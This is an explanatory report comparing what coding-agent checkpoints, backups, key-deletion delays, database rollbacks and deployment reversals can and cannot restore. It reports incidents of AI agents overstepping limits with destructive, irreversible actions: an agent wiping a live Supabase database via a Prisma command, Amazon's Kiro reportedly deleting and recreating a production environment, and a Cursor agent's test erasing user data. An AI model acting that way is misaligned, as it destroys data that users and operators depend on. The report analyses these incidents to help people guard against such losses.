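Deleting a managed database, which a cloud company runs for its customers, can also delete its backups. Amazon's service normally deletes the automatic backups along with the database unless the customer chooses to keep them, but it keeps snapshots that the customer made by hand. Grigorev's automatic snapshots disappeared from his console in this way. Because the choice to keep automatic backups is an option on the delete request, an agent that deletes the wrong database also decides what happens to them.

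Other backups expire. Owners often set rules that remove old copies to save money, and AWS's *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket* describes rules that permanently remove older versions. Seven days of backups are plenty for recovering a missing website, but if an agent empties a rarely used column of a customer database and nobody opens that column until the end of the month, every surviving copy may be missing the data.

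Backups can also fail, as one did with Swedish television's lost season, and database backups can fail unnoticed in many ways. PostgreSQL relies on a script to archive its log files, and deletes its own copy of a file once the script signals success. If the script signals success without having saved the file, that part of the log is lost, and no recovery can get past the gap. PostgreSQL also normally archives the log only when a 16 MB file is full, which can take hours on a server with little activity. The administrator can make it start a new file about once a minute. With that setting, the shop in the example would lose up to about six orders if its disk failed, and without it possibly many more.

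The only convincing test of a backup is restoring it. A list of backups in a console shows that the backup program ran, but not that the files are complete or that anyone knows how to restore them. Occasionally restoring to a separate server also gives the owner a realistic idea of how long it takes.

### Encryption keys

Cloud services commonly encrypt stored data, often with a key held by a separate key-management service. A backup of an encrypted disk usually depends on the same key as the disk, so destroying that key makes the disk and every backup encrypted with it unreadable, wherever they are stored. Google calls such data "crypto-shredded". An agent asked to remove unused keys could do more damage with one request that destroys a key still in use than by deleting every file it can reach.

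For this reason, the three largest providers delay the destruction of a key and let customers cancel it in the meantime.

| Service | Default wait | Possible range | Shortest wait in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Key Management Service | 30 days | 7 to 30 days | 7 days |
| Google Cloud Key Management Service | 30 days | 24 hours to 120 days, fixed when someone creates the key | 24 hours for most keys |
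| Azure Key Vault | 90 days | 7 to 90 days, fixed when someone creates the vault | None, if purge protection is off |

The ranges for Google come from Google Cloud's documentation, which allows keys that accept only imported material to be destroyed with no wait. Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* gives the 30-day default, but comments in the sample code on the same page still give 24 hours. An agent that relied on the sample code would give its user the wrong deadline.

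Azure's recovery period is the longest but also the easiest to get around. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault soft delete overview* explains that permanently deleting a key takes two steps, deleting it and then "purging" it. Someone with both permissions can purge a key immediately after deleting it. An optional setting, purge protection, prevents anyone from purging the key until the period ends, and the company states that even Microsoft cannot override the setting. Purge protection is off by default, but Microsoft notes that most Azure services that use the vault's keys, including storage, require it.

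The waiting period before a key is deleted helps only if someone notices the problem in time. AWS stops a key from working as soon as someone schedules its deletion, so a program that needs it should fail while there is still time to cancel. But a running system may already have unlocked its data and carry on normally until it next needs the key, perhaps at a restart weeks later. Key pairs are riskier because anyone with the public half can go on encrypting messages without any warning, and nobody will be able to read them once the private half is gone. AWS keeps no record of what a key has encrypted. If the owner is unsure whether a key is still needed, AWS recommends disabling it instead, since the owner can switch it back on at any time.

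After the wait, the loss is final because the key can't feasibly be guessed. A standard 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁷⁷. A trillion computers each trying a trillion keys a second would need more than 10⁴⁵ years to go through them. Unlike with a deleted file, the provider's staff normally can't help. Some key material may stay in Google's systems for up to 45 days after the scheduled time, but Google Cloud states that customers can't recover it.

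There are a few exceptions. Google lets customers who originally imported a key import the same material again. AWS allows this for some kinds of key, but not for ordinary symmetric keys, which both encrypt and decrypt. AWS ties data encrypted with a symmetric key to that key's identity as well as its secret value, so a new key loaded with a perfect copy of the secret still could not decrypt the old data.

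## What do checkpoint features in coding agents restore, and what do they miss?

Versioning, locked retention and point-in-time recovery mostly depend on the owner having set them up in time. Many coding agents come with checkpoints, which are saved copies of the project's files, the conversation or both. The user can return to a checkpoint with one command, without having planned ahead. But the agent's maker decides what a checkpoint includes, and that varies a lot between products.

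Most products either copy each file just before the agent's editing tool changes it or record the whole project folder in a hidden Git repository.

### Copying each file before an edit

Claude Code, the agent Grigorev was using, copies one file at a time.

1. The user sends the prompt, and Claude Code starts a new checkpoint.
2. The model requests an edit to `shipping.js`. Before carrying out the request, the program saves a copy of the file as it stands.
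3. The model creates a new file, `rates.js`, which has no earlier version to copy.
4. The user dislikes the result, types `/rewind` and picks her prompt from a list. The program puts the old `shipping.js` back and deletes `rates.js`.

The menu also lets her restore only the files or only the conversation. Restoring only the conversation leaves the edited files as they are.

A single prompt can lead to dozens of edits, and the user can only rewind them together. Claude Code keeps copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session. According to Anthropic, the tool deletes a session's copies about 30 days after saving the last one, unless the user changes that setting. After that, a rewind can fail with the message "No files were restored."

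Checkpoints work for editing tools because each request names the file it will change, so the program can save a copy first. A shell command may not name the files it will change. For example, `python cleanup.py` might change nothing or empty a folder, and it's hard to determine which before running it. Claude Code therefore doesn't track files that shell commands change, with one exception. If the editing tool has already changed a file in the main conversation, a saved copy exists, and Anthropic notes that a rewind then also reverses what a shell command did to that file.

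Checkpoints can also miss edits by subagents, which are separate runs of the model that each take on part of a job in their own conversation. Rewinding in Claude Code usually doesn't undo these edits, and Anthropic advises using Git for them. Cursor has the same problem, which its support team called a known issue in the spring 2026 forum thread *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents*. A user who rewinds after giving part of a job to subagents may end up with a project that mixes old and new versions.

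When rewinding, Claude Code also skips linked files and reports how many it skipped. A link makes one stored file appear in several folders. The package manager pnpm uses links to let many projects share one copy of a library, and writing to a link during a rewind could change the library for all of them. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code wrote and deleted through links.

Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, uses the same design in its code editor. According to the company's *Checkpoints and rewind*, updated in November 2026, Kiro doesn't track shell commands or file changes made by MCP tools, the outside programs that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol. The company also warns that restoring a checkpoint discards any edits the user made by hand to a file after Kiro copied it.

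### What Git keeps and what it doesn't

Anthropic and Cursor both tell users to rely on Git for permanent history, which Git keeps in a folder named `.git` inside the project. Git saves a permanent version only when somebody makes a commit, which records the full contents of every tracked file. Commits leave out untracked files, which nobody has added to Git yet, and ignored files, which the project excludes through a list called `.gitignore`. Ignored files usually include installed packages, build output, passwords and local databases.

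Suppose a user commits at 09:00. By noon she has rewritten `shipping.js`, created `notes.md` and put a payment password in `.env`, which Git is set to ignore. If an agent then deletes all three files, Git can restore only the 09:00 version of `shipping.js`.

Git's own cleaning commands can do the same damage. An agent may well use them to undo its bad edits, and they don't distinguish its changes from the user's.

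| Work at risk | Command that destroys it | What Git still has |
|---|---|---|
| Uncommitted changes to a tracked file | `git reset --hard`, `git restore` or `git checkout` on the file | The last committed version |
| Untracked files | `git clean -fd` | Nothing |
| Ignored files | `git clean -fdx` | Nothing |
| Commits removed from a branch | `git reset --hard` to an earlier commit | The commits themselves, normally for about 30 days |

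If the user had already staged a file for the next commit, Git may keep its contents for a couple of weeks, but without the file's name. The `git_reset` tool that Waghmare and Sufi rated R3 only unstaged files. Running `git reset --hard` also overwrites them.

Commits are much safer than the working files, but deleting the project folder also deletes `.git`, where the commits are stored. They can then be recovered only from a copy elsewhere, such as one on GitHub.

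The ignore list can include files that a user needs and cannot replace. A Cursor user described such a case in *Include `.gitignore`ed files in checkpoint*, a forum post from summer 2026. The agent wrote a test that used the application's real data folder instead of a temporary one. The test started by resetting that folder, which deleted the user's content, chat logs and private keys. Git ignored the folder, and there was no backup. The user recovered one item from a separate repository and lost most of the rest. According to the post-mortem, "no shell command ever said 'delete'," so someone checking the agent's commands would probably have missed the deletion.

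### Recording the whole folder

The second design uses Git's storage without waiting for the user to commit. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, keeps a separate repository in the user's home folder, and the project's own history stays untouched. In Google's *Checkpointing*, the company describes these steps:

1. The model requests a file edit, and the user approves it.
2. Before making the edit, the program commits the state of all the project's files to the hidden repository. It also saves the conversation and the requested edit.
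3. If the user later runs `/restore`, the program puts the files and the conversation back. It then offers the original edit again, and she can run it, change it or ignore it.

Because the snapshot holds the whole folder, restoring it can bring back a file that a shell command later deleted. But if the user writes a page of notes after the agent's last edit, and the agent's next command deletes them, no snapshot contains the notes.

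Tabnine says that shell commands don't trigger checkpoints in its command-line agent. It also says the agent makes no checkpoints in automatic mode, because it saves them while waiting for the user's approval. Users therefore have no checkpoints when they aren't reviewing each action, which is when they need them most.

Cline, another coding agent, saves checkpoints more often, committing the project to a hidden repository after every tool use, including shell commands. Cline's *Checkpoints* presents this as a reason to let the agent work without approvals, because "the cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero." That is fair for mistakes in the project's files, but a checkpoint can't restore a deleted cloud disk or unsend an email.

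OpenCode, an open-source agent, takes a snapshot before and after each model step, and an undo restores only the paths that changed in between. This includes project files that a shell command deleted, but not ignored files, untracked files over 2 MiB or anything outside the session's folder. OpenCode's *Undo* also lists things that shell commands can change but an undo can't restore, including databases, running services, network resources and the state of the project's own Git repository. If a step fails or the user interrupts it, OpenCode has no finished snapshot for that step, and the step's changes may remain.

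Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, tries to recognise dangerous commands. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* lists the commands that trigger a snapshot, including `rm`, `mv`, `truncate` and Git's `reset`, `clean` and `checkout`. Such a list catches common accidents, but it would not match a command that runs a test, so it could have missed the Cursor user's loss. Hermes also makes at most one snapshot per folder in each turn of the conversation. If the agent writes a file with a script and deletes it later in the same turn, the snapshot may have been taken before the file existed.

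These products leave files out mainly to save space. A JavaScript project can contain tens of thousands of installed library files, and Hermes skips those folders, along with any file over 10 MB. Including every ignored file would have saved the Cursor user's data, but it would also have copied passwords and keys to a second place on the disk. OpenCode already warns that its snapshots can contain secrets, since they hold the full contents of the files they cover.

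### Replit's rollback and its two databases

Replit can cover more because it hosts the whole project on its own servers. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a checkpoint includes all project files, installed packages, settings, the conversation and the contents of the database. The agent makes one after it finishes a feature, reaches a milestone or tests its changes, and before it tries to fix a serious error. Neon, which supplies Replit's databases, says a checkpoint pairs a Git commit with a database "branch", a version of the database as it stood at that moment. A user can preview an old version of the app running on its old data before deciding to go back.

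Replit now keeps an app's development database, which the agent uses for building and testing, separate from the production database, which holds the live data. Its documentation is inconsistent about whether a rollback also restores the development database. According to *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, the older page, a rollback leaves the database alone unless the user selects "Database" under the additional options. According to a newer page on restoring databases, a rollback restores the development database along with the code. The newer page also describes a confirmation dialog that lists everything the rollback will change, and that list is the safest guide.

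According to both pages, a rollback doesn't restore the production database. For that, the user needs a separate point-in-time restore, which Replit turns on when it creates the database. The default restore window is seven days. Customers on the Pro, Teams and Enterprise plans can extend it to 28 days, and any customer can shorten it to six hours or turn off point-in-time restore.

If an agent wipes a column of customers' phone numbers in the live database and nobody notices for eight days, the restore window must reach back more than eight days to recover them. Restoring to that point discards every change made since, as with the shop in the earlier example. Daily backups, which Replit (2026) announced in September, might also help. Core customers can keep them for seven days, and customers on the higher plans for up to 28.

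After a restore, Replit allows the user to restore again to an earlier moment but not to a later one. If she isn't sure when the damage happened, it is safer to start with the latest plausible time and work backwards. If she first restored to noon and then found that the damage had happened at 15:20, she couldn't get the three hours of good data back.

When a daily backup is restored, Replit keeps the data that the backup replaces, but the customer needs the support team to get that data back. This makes the restore R3 on Waghmare and Sufi's scale.

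To return the whole app to an earlier state, the user restores the production database, rolls the code back to the matching checkpoint and publishes the app again. If she doesn't roll back the code, the new code runs on old data.

### How the products compare

Companies change these features often, and users don't always notice. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent, used to have an `/undo` command. It relied on "ghost commits", which are snapshots that no branch points to, according to *feat: git tooling for undo*, the code change that introduced them. The command left untracked and ignored files alone unless the program had specifically included them. In March 2026, *Codex CLI Feature Flags and TUI Tuning* (Vaughan, 2026) reported that the command was off by default. In about late April, OpenAI (2026) removed the snapshots in a code change, and the undo function now only reports that it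 is unavailable.

Codex can still drop recent turns from the model's context with `thread/rollback`, described in OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, but this leaves the files unchanged. Lin explains in *feat(app-server): thread/rollback API* that a code editor offering undo through Codex has to reverse the file changes itself.

Some Codex users want the old `/undo` command back. The opening post of */undo and Conversation Pollution in Codex*, on OpenAI's forum, cites a GitHub reply saying that people commit with Git or ask Codex to undo its own work. Asking Codex can work well for a small edit, because the old text is probably still in the conversation, but it can't bring back a deleted file that the model never read. Another user in the thread had only just learned that Codex didn't take snapshots by default, and wrote a tool to restore the code.

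Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, shows the trade-off between the two designs. In one version of GitHub's documentation, rewinding returns the whole workspace to a Git snapshot, which reverses changes made by shell commands but also discards the user's own edits and deletes every file created since. In another version, rewinding restores only files Copilot changed and skips any that the user edited afterwards. Copilot doesn't record a turn that changes more than 500 files, so this rewind may be unable to reverse a very large mistake. The second version also keeps the old warning about losing manual edits, which contradicts its statement that edited files are skipped.

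Cursor makes a checkpoint on every prompt in which the agent changes code, according to its support staff in the forum thread *Cursor 3*. Agents that run in the cloud have no restore button because their changes happen on a remote machine, as a reply in *Restore Checkpoint not an option* explains. In an older report, *Lost dozens of files*, an agent moved an app's code with a shell command. Restoring a checkpoint then deleted the files from the new location without putting them back in the old one. Cursor may have fixed this since.

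| Agent | What triggers a checkpoint | Files changed by shell commands | Databases | Files outside the project | How long copies last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Each prompt | Only files the editing tool also changed | No | Not stated | 100 latest checkpoints, about 30 days |
| Cursor | Each prompt in which the agent changes code | Not reliably | No | No | Until an automatic clean-up, period not stated |
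| Kiro (editor) | Each prompt | No | No | Not stated | Not stated |
| Gemini CLI, off by default | An approved file edit | Only if a snapshot already holds them | No | No | Not stated |
| Codex CLI | Nothing since about April 2026 | No | No | No | No copies |
| Hermes Agent, off by default | A file edit or a listed command, once per folder per turn | Yes, for listed commands | No | Only in the edited file's own project | 20 checkpoints per project, 7 days after last use |
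| Replit | A finished feature, a milestone or a serious error | Yes | Development database only | No | Production history 7 days, up to 28 on higher plans |

Kiro's command-line version has an experimental feature that stores checkpoints in a hidden repository. According to Kiro's *Checkpointing*, Kiro deletes the repository when the session ends, so a user who closes the program before noticing a mistake has no checkpoint to return to.

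### One session, five steps

Suppose the user sends a single prompt asking an agent to tidy up the shop's shipping code. The project has an ordinary Git repository, and its development database runs as a separate PostgreSQL server. The agent does five things:

1. It edits `shipping.js` and `shipping.test.js` with its editing tool.
2. It runs `rm -r samples`, which deletes a folder of example orders that the user wrote yesterday and hasn't committed.
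3. It installs a date library with `npm install`. This changes two tracked files that list the project's packages and adds the library to `node_modules`, a folder on the ignore list.
4. It applies a schema migration, a change to the structure of the database, that drops the column for customers' fax numbers.
5. It commits the changes to the code and pushes them to a public repository on GitHub.

She doesn't like the result and rewinds to the moment before her prompt.

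| Step | Claude Code (file copies) | OpenCode (hidden Git repository) | Replit (hosted project) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two edited files | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| Deleted `samples` folder | Lost | Restored, except files over 2 MiB | Restored |
| Installed package | Stays | Package lists restored, library stays on disk | Restored |
| Dropped database column | Stays dropped | Stays dropped | Restored in development, not in production |
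| Push to a public repository | Stays public | Stays public | Stays public |

Claude Code reverses one of the five steps. OpenCode reverses two and part of a third. Replit can reverse four if the agent worked on the development database and a checkpoint exists from just before the prompt.

The results depend on details the user may never have thought about. If `samples` had been on the ignore list, OpenCode would have lost it too. Gemini CLI would restore the folder even though `rm` doesn't trigger a checkpoint, because the snapshot taken before the first edit includes it. Hermes's snapshot would also include the folder, but plain `/rollback` restores only files that Hermes's editing tools wrote. The user would probably need to add `--all`, which also overwrites her own later edits.

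The leftover package is mostly harmless. With OpenCode, `npm ci` would rebuild `node_modules` from the restored dependency lists. With Claude Code, the lists still include the library, so she would have to uninstall it. But packages can run scripts during installation, and none of the checkpoint features that run on a user's own computer tracks what those scripts do elsewhere on the machine.

The dropped column is worse. After a rewind in Claude Code or OpenCode, the old code is back and still expects a column for fax numbers, which the database no longer has. The shop worked before the prompt and may have worked after it, but the rewind has produced a combination that nobody ever tested. (If the database were a single SQLite file in the project folder, a hidden repository could have restored it with the other files, provided Git didn't ignore it and it wasn't too large.)

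Neither Claude Code nor OpenCode removes the commit that the agent pushed. Git therefore lists the restored files as uncommitted changes, and anyone who opens the public repository still sees the agent's version. If the developer also rewound the conversation, the model has no record of the migration or the push, and she has to remember both herself.

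## Can a change to a production system be rolled back?

In the last example, the rewind left old code running against a database that had lost a column. That wastes an afternoon on a developer's own computer, but it can stop a business if it happens on a production system, the live copy of a program and its data that customers use. A deployment puts a new version of the program into that system. Agents increasingly work on production systems. *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* (Knight, 2026) reports that AI agents create 60% of the new databases at Supabase, a company that hosts databases for app developers.

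### Going back to the previous version

Reverting the program itself is usually quick, because a team can deploy a new version without deleting the old one. In a blue-green deployment, the team runs the old version on one set of servers and the new version on another, and a router sends visitors to one of them. The team can go back in seconds by pointing the router at the old servers, as long as nobody has shut them down to save money.

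A gradual or "canary" release limits how much the new version can do before anyone notices a fault. The shop from the earlier example takes six orders a minute. If the router sends 2% of visitors to the new version and somebody spots a fault after 25 minutes, about three orders will have gone through the faulty code, compared with 150 after a full release.

Teams can also put new code behind a feature switch, a setting that turns the code on or off while the program runs. They can then undo the change without a deployment.

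All of these methods restore the old code, but none reverses what the new code did while it ran. Suppose the faulty version took three orders without charging for shipping. After the rollback, those orders are still in the database without the charge, and the customers have confirmations showing the lower price. Someone has to find the orders, which is easy only if the program recorded which version handled each one. An agent may correctly report that the rollback succeeded without mentioning the orders.

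New data can also make a rollback unsafe. If the new version of an online shop's software stores delivery dates in a different format, the old version might crash when it reads an order saved by the new version. The longer the new version runs, the more of its data the old version has to read, so a rollback that was safe after five minutes may break the shop after a week.

### What a down migration brings back

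The old and new versions of a program usually share one database, so changes to the database's structure are often harder to reverse than changes to the program. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, describes the schema migrations that make such changes as files of SQL database commands that run in order. Madden works for Prisma, which makes a popular migration tool. Many tools let developers pair each "up" migration with a "down" migration that reverses the structural change, but a down migration can't restore values that nobody saved.

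| Up migration | Value before | Value after "up" | Value after "down" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a column for gift notes | No column | Empty, then whatever customers type | No column, and the notes are gone |
| Drop the fax column | 555 0142 | No column | Empty |
| Turn whole numbers into text | 42 | "42" | 42 |
| Turn postcodes from text into numbers | "02139" | 2139 | "2139" |
| Round prices to whole dollars | 19.50 | 20 | 20.00 |
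| Keep only the date of each order | 14 March, 16:40 | 14 March | 14 March, 00:00 |
| Merge first and last names | "Mary Ann" and "Lee" | "Mary Ann Lee" | "Mary" and "Ann Lee" |

Adding a column is easy to reverse at first because the column is empty. If it stores customers' gift notes, though, running the down migration a week later would delete every note typed since. Prisma 8, the newest version, labels each operation as additive, widening, data or destructive. These labels describe only the forward change, and reversing an additive change means dropping what it added.

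Dropping a column is the standard case in which a rollback appears to work but doesn't restore the data. The down migration recreates the column with the right name and type, so the old code runs without errors, but every customer's fax number is blank. According to PostgreSQL's *Modifying Tables*, the data in a dropped column disappears. PostgreSQL actually only hides the column at first, and the old values stay on the disk until later updates rewrite their rows. No ordinary command makes them visible again, so they matter mostly to someone who needs the data erased. To get the numbers back, the shop would need a copy, perhaps through point-in-time recovery.

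Some teams simply forbid the operation. retrofit's *Review schema-change branches against a production snapshot without reloading it* (2026), a vendor's demonstration, runs proposed migrations on a copy that resembles the live database. Migrations that add or rename a column go up and come back down, and the copy ends up where it started. A migration that drops a column stops before anything runs, because the team's policy doesn't allow it. (A rename reverses exactly, but until someone reverses it, any program that still uses the old name fails.)

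Changing a column's type can destroy data less noticeably than dropping the column. PostgreSQL's *ALTER TABLE* describes how the database converts existing values when a column changes type. If it has no automatic conversion, as from text to whole numbers, it stops with an error message that suggests supplying a conversion rule. If an agent follows that suggestion on a column of postcodes, the migration succeeds but the postcodes lose their leading zeros. Madden describes the same pattern in other database tools, whose error messages name the option that overrides the protection.

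### Which databases can reverse a structural change before it commits?

A down migration is a second change made after the first one is final. While a transaction is still open, PostgreSQL can roll back nearly every structural change, including the deletion of a table. According to the PostgreSQL wiki's *Transactional DDL in PostgreSQL*, the exceptions are creating or dropping a whole database or a tablespace, which is a storage location. CYBERTEC, a PostgreSQL consultancy, names another exception, the command that builds an index while the database stays in use, which can't run inside an ordinary transaction.

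MySQL commits structural changes, such as deleting a table, immediately. *Statements That Cannot Be Rolled Back*, a page in the MySQL 9.7 manual, covers statements that create, drop or alter tables and advises developers to keep them out of transactions. Another page explains that such a statement also commits whatever the transaction has done so far.

This can happen even to an agent that is trying to be careful. Suppose it opens a transaction, deletes 400 orders that look like tests, and plans to check the result before committing. Before the check, it adds a column to another table, and MySQL commits the deletion first. The check then shows that 30 of the orders were real. The agent sends `ROLLBACK` and MySQL returns "Query OK", but the orders stay deleted.

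| Database | Can `ROLLBACK` reverse a structural change? | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | Yes | Whole databases, tablespaces, indexes built while in use |
| MySQL and MariaDB | No | Creating a temporary table doesn't force a commit, but `ROLLBACK` doesn't remove the table either |
| Oracle | No | A separate feature keeps several versions of some objects |
| SQL Server | Mostly | Not for several kinds of change in one of its isolation modes |
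| DB2, Informix and Firebird | Yes | None listed |

The rows for Oracle, SQL Server and the last three databases are based on the wiki's comparison, which covers old versions. The documentation for MariaDB, which grew out of MySQL, describes the same automatic commits.

Since version 8.0, MySQL has either fully applied or fully undone each statement that changes the database's structure, even if the server crashes partway through. But a migration often contains several such statements. If the third of four fails, MySQL keeps the first two, leaving the database with a structure that matches neither the old version of the program nor the new one. PostgreSQL can run all four in one transaction and undo them together.

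Even in PostgreSQL, there is little time to roll back a migration this way. Changing a table normally locks it until the transaction ends, so operators can't keep the transaction open for an hour to see whether customers report problems. Once the migration commits, undoing it requires a down migration or a copy of the data.

### Expand and contract

Developers can spread a risky migration over several small deployments so that the old program keeps working for most of the process. They first expand the database to work with both the old and new programs, and later contract it to work with only the new one. Suppose the shop wants to split its `full_name` column into `first_name` and `last_name`. The original program, A, reads and writes only `full_name`.

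| Step | Change | Does program A still work? | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Add | Create the two new columns, empty and optional | Yes | Drop the new columns |
| 2. Write to both | Deploy program B, which reads `full_name` but writes to all three columns | Yes | Redeploy A |
| 3. Copy old data | Fill the new columns for existing customers | Yes | Empty the new columns |
| 4. Switch reads | Deploy program C, which reads the new columns but still writes to all three | Yes, but this is the last step at which it does | Redeploy A or B |
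| 5. Stop the old writes | Deploy program D, which uses only the new columns | No, because `full_name` is now out of date | Redeploy C, or refresh `full_name` and then redeploy A or B |
| 6. Drop | Delete `full_name` | No | Only from a copy, because this step destroys data |

The copying has to come after the release of program B. Otherwise, a customer who signed up just after the copy would have a full name and nothing in the new columns. The team also has to wait until no server is still running A, because a gradual release leaves both programs running for a while.

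Going back to A after step 3 is safe for customers, but the new columns go out of date. If Maria Santos changes her name to Maria Oliveira while A is running, `full_name` is correct but `last_name` is still Santos. Before moving forward again, the team has to repeat the copy, overwriting existing values as well as filling in blanks.

Step 5 causes a different kind of loss from step 6. After step 5, program A would still start and show names, but it would show the wrong name for anyone who had changed theirs and no name for new customers. (If `full_name` is a required field, the team has to make it optional first, or D can't save new customers.) A short command can repair the missing and wrong names by joining the other two columns to rebuild `full_name`.

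Step 6 deletes any information the split failed to copy. If the copying rule dropped suffixes, "Samuel Ortiz Jr." became "Samuel" and "Ortiz", and only `full_name` still contains the "Jr." Many teams therefore wait weeks before this step. A cautious team might also rename the column first. Any forgotten report that still uses it will then fail at once, and the team can quickly change the name back.

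An agent asked to "split the name column" could do all of this in one migration that adds the columns, copies the names and drops the original column. The migration would take a few seconds and probably look correct. But program A would fail immediately, so the shop couldn't return to it if program D had a bug.

### The Prisma case, July 2026

Careful steps don't help if the tool that plans a migration wipes the live database. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), this happened on 28 July 2026 to a developer who had asked Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 to repair the schema of a personal project on Supabase and had given the agent access to the live database. The most detailed retelling of the developer's Reddit post is Antipov's (2026) *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame").

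The project used Prisma. Older versions of Prisma work out what structure a project's migrations should produce by replaying them in a disposable second database, called the shadow database. Prisma empties this database at the start of every run, without a confirmation prompt. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command for comparing two structures, and gave the live database's address as that of the shadow database.

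Prisma wiped all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from an outdated folder of migrations. This deleted nearly 130 records about software tools, 21 saved comparisons, and the site's users, reviews and likes. Prisma couldn't recreate the tables for blog posts and access keys because the old migrations didn't include them. Supabase's databases run on PostgreSQL, which can roll back a dropped table only before the change is committed, and Prisma had already committed the changes. The agent then stopped and told the developer what it had done.

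Backups restored part of what was lost. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the rest from data that survived elsewhere, and had to refill the site by hand.

The accounts differ on what caused the loss. The developer blamed the model, which had wiped the database within ten minutes although weaker models never had. Antipov puts more blame on the agent's access, which let it run dangerous commands on a live system without isolation or approval. Madden argues that such losses "aren't really agent failures. They're tool failures", and that putting one address in the wrong field turns planning a migration into erasing a database.

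Other users' reports support Madden. *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command* (2026) describes a Railway customer making the same mistake with the same command, which left only Prisma's own record of migrations in the database. Another Railway customer, yura250292 (2026), reported the same mistake on 22 May in *Production Data Loss*. Neither post mentions an agent, though an agent could have run the command in either case.

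Prisma has a commercial interest in this explanation, because Madden's article promotes Prisma 8, which has no shadow database. Prisma 8 compares two recorded versions of a database's structure without connecting to any database, and it stops a migration if the database isn't at the version the migration starts from. This design would remove this hazard, but many projects still use older versions, and Prisma 8 was still a release candidate in October, according to *We closed 330 of your most-requested issues with Prisma ORM 8* (Datta, 2026). Madden also concedes that no tool can stop an agent that has the live database's password from connecting directly and running any command it chooses.

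The loss probably required both a command that erases data without confirmation and an agent that had the live system's address.

### Changes that outlast the rollback

Some changes spread to computers that the team doesn't control. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a name such as `shop.example` into the numeric address of a server. Each DNS record has a "time to live", which sets how long other computers may keep a copy. Suppose the time to live is 24 hours, and an agent points the shop's name at the wrong server at 10:00 and corrects it at 10:05. An internet provider that looked up the name at 10:04 may send its customers to the wrong server until 10:04 the next day. Some large public DNS services let anyone request a fresh lookup, but most providers don't.

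If the team shortens the time to live to five minutes and waits a day for the old copies to expire before making the change, a mistake lasts about five minutes after it is corrected. Shortening the time to live after the mistake does not affect copies already cached.

Queued jobs can also remain after a rollback. Programs often put slow work, such as sending emails, into a queue and do it later. Suppose a faulty version queues 5,000 notices telling customers that their orders are cancelled, and 600 have gone out by the time the team restores the old version. The old version will send the other 4,400 unless someone pauses the queue and removes them. An agent told only to "roll back the deployment" might not do this.

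Phone apps are even harder to roll back. An app store can stop offering a faulty version, but phones that have installed it keep it. The company has to publish the old code again under a higher version number and wait for people to update. Some take months, and some never do. A feature switch can help if the app reads it from the company's server, because the company can then turn off the faulty part on every phone that is online. Installed apps also slow down migrations. If the shop's app expects the server to send a `full_name`, the server has to keep sending one long after the database has dropped that column.

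### Tools that delete and recreate

Terraform, the program involved in the DataTalks.Club deletion, can also delete resources when someone only edits the description of the infrastructure. It changes the existing resource if it can, but some settings can't be changed on an existing resource, so Terraform deletes the resource and creates a new one. Its preview of the changes marks these cases with the words "forces replacement".

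Replacing a web server is nearly harmless because the new server starts from the same stored image, though it may have a different address, which breaks any other system that saved the old one. Replacing a database can erase its data. On Amazon's managed databases, for example, the administrator's user name is fixed at creation, so a one-line edit to it makes Terraform replace the database with an empty one. Restoring the old line reverses the edit but doesn't recover the data, because Terraform then replaces the empty database with another empty one. The data can be recovered only from a snapshot.

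Amazon can reject any request to delete a protected database, and Terraform can stop a plan that would destroy a resource marked as protected. Terraform also takes a final snapshot before deleting an Amazon database, unless the configuration skips that step. But an agent with permission to change the configuration can often change these settings too.

### The Kiro dispute

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let Amazon's Kiro agent change a system in mid-December 2025, and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Four people familiar with the matter said this caused a 13-hour interruption. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that this and another AI-related outage were "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon disputed the report in an unusually sharp reply, and GeekWire summarised both.

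Amazon called the event brief and "extremely limited", and attributed it to a misconfigured role, meaning wrongly set access permissions. It affected AWS Cost Explorer, a service customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. The company received no customer inquiries about it. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting by default, and that the same problem could have arisen with any tool or by hand. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon also said that the staff member involved had "broader permissions than expected".

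Amazon also denied that a second event had affected AWS. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The two accounts overlap, and both can be true. The newspaper's sources describe what the agent did, while Amazon describes why it was able to do it. Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved but calls this a coincidence, and its published statement doesn't address whether Kiro chose to delete the environment. Neither side has published a technical record that would settle how much the agent's choice mattered. The anonymous employees may be exaggerating, and Amazon has a commercial interest in Kiro, which it sells to customers.

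The argument continued in March over a separate run of outages. Fortune reported that internal Amazon documents first cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but that someone deleted the reference before the meeting about the outages. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

The service came back in the December case, and neither side mentions any lost data. But if the newspaper's sources are right about the duration, customers in that region went without the tool for 13 hours during the rebuild. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to production systems, so someone can object before a deletion starts.

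## Can a sent message or a published page be taken back?

When the shop's faulty software queued 5,000 cancellation notices, the team could still remove the 4,400 that were waiting, but not the 600 already in customers' mailboxes. Exact restoration requires that no outsider has seen the change. Sending a message or publishing a page nearly always breaks that condition, because the purpose is to give others a copy. Whether anything can still be done depends mostly on who controls the copies.

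### Why email has no recall

Mail servers pass messages to one another using a simple protocol called SMTP.

1. The sender's server connects to the recipient's server and names the sender and the recipient.
2. It transmits the text and any attachments.
3. The recipient's server replies with a code that means it accepts the message and takes over the job of delivering it.

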